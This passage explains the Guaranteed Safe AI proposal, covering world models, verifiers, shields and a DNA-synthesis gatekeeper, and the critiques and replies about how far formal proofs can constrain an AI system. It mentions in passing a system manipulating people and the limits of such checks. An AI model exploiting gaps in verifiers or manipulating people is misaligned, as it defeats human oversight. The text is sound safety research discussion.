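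The world model lets the verifier judge outcomes instead of outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are higher still. For models that must include people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving the system safe for each one.

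In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that formal verification only moves the problem, since somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point with examples. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only bugs in the program, which by one analysis account for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

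Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps still gives a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 10,000. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But people may still not have such a model that they can check before the dangerous system exists.

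Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be true but need not be exact. For example, it can give an upper limit of 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Shields rely on the same idea, but they block safe actions when the model is too broad. One commenter asked how anybody would build such a model of human psychology. The verifier could approve very few actions if the model had to include everything a clever system might talk people into doing.

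Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to the DNA example in the same discussion that nobody had proposed calculating which sequences are safe for humans. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper in front of the synthesis machine would refuse all others. Proving that the gatekeeper enforces the list is far easier than proving that a sequence is safe, and the list confines the agent to actions that people have already judged. The board still has to judge each sequence correctly, and an agent that designs a new medicine has to wait for the board's judgment.
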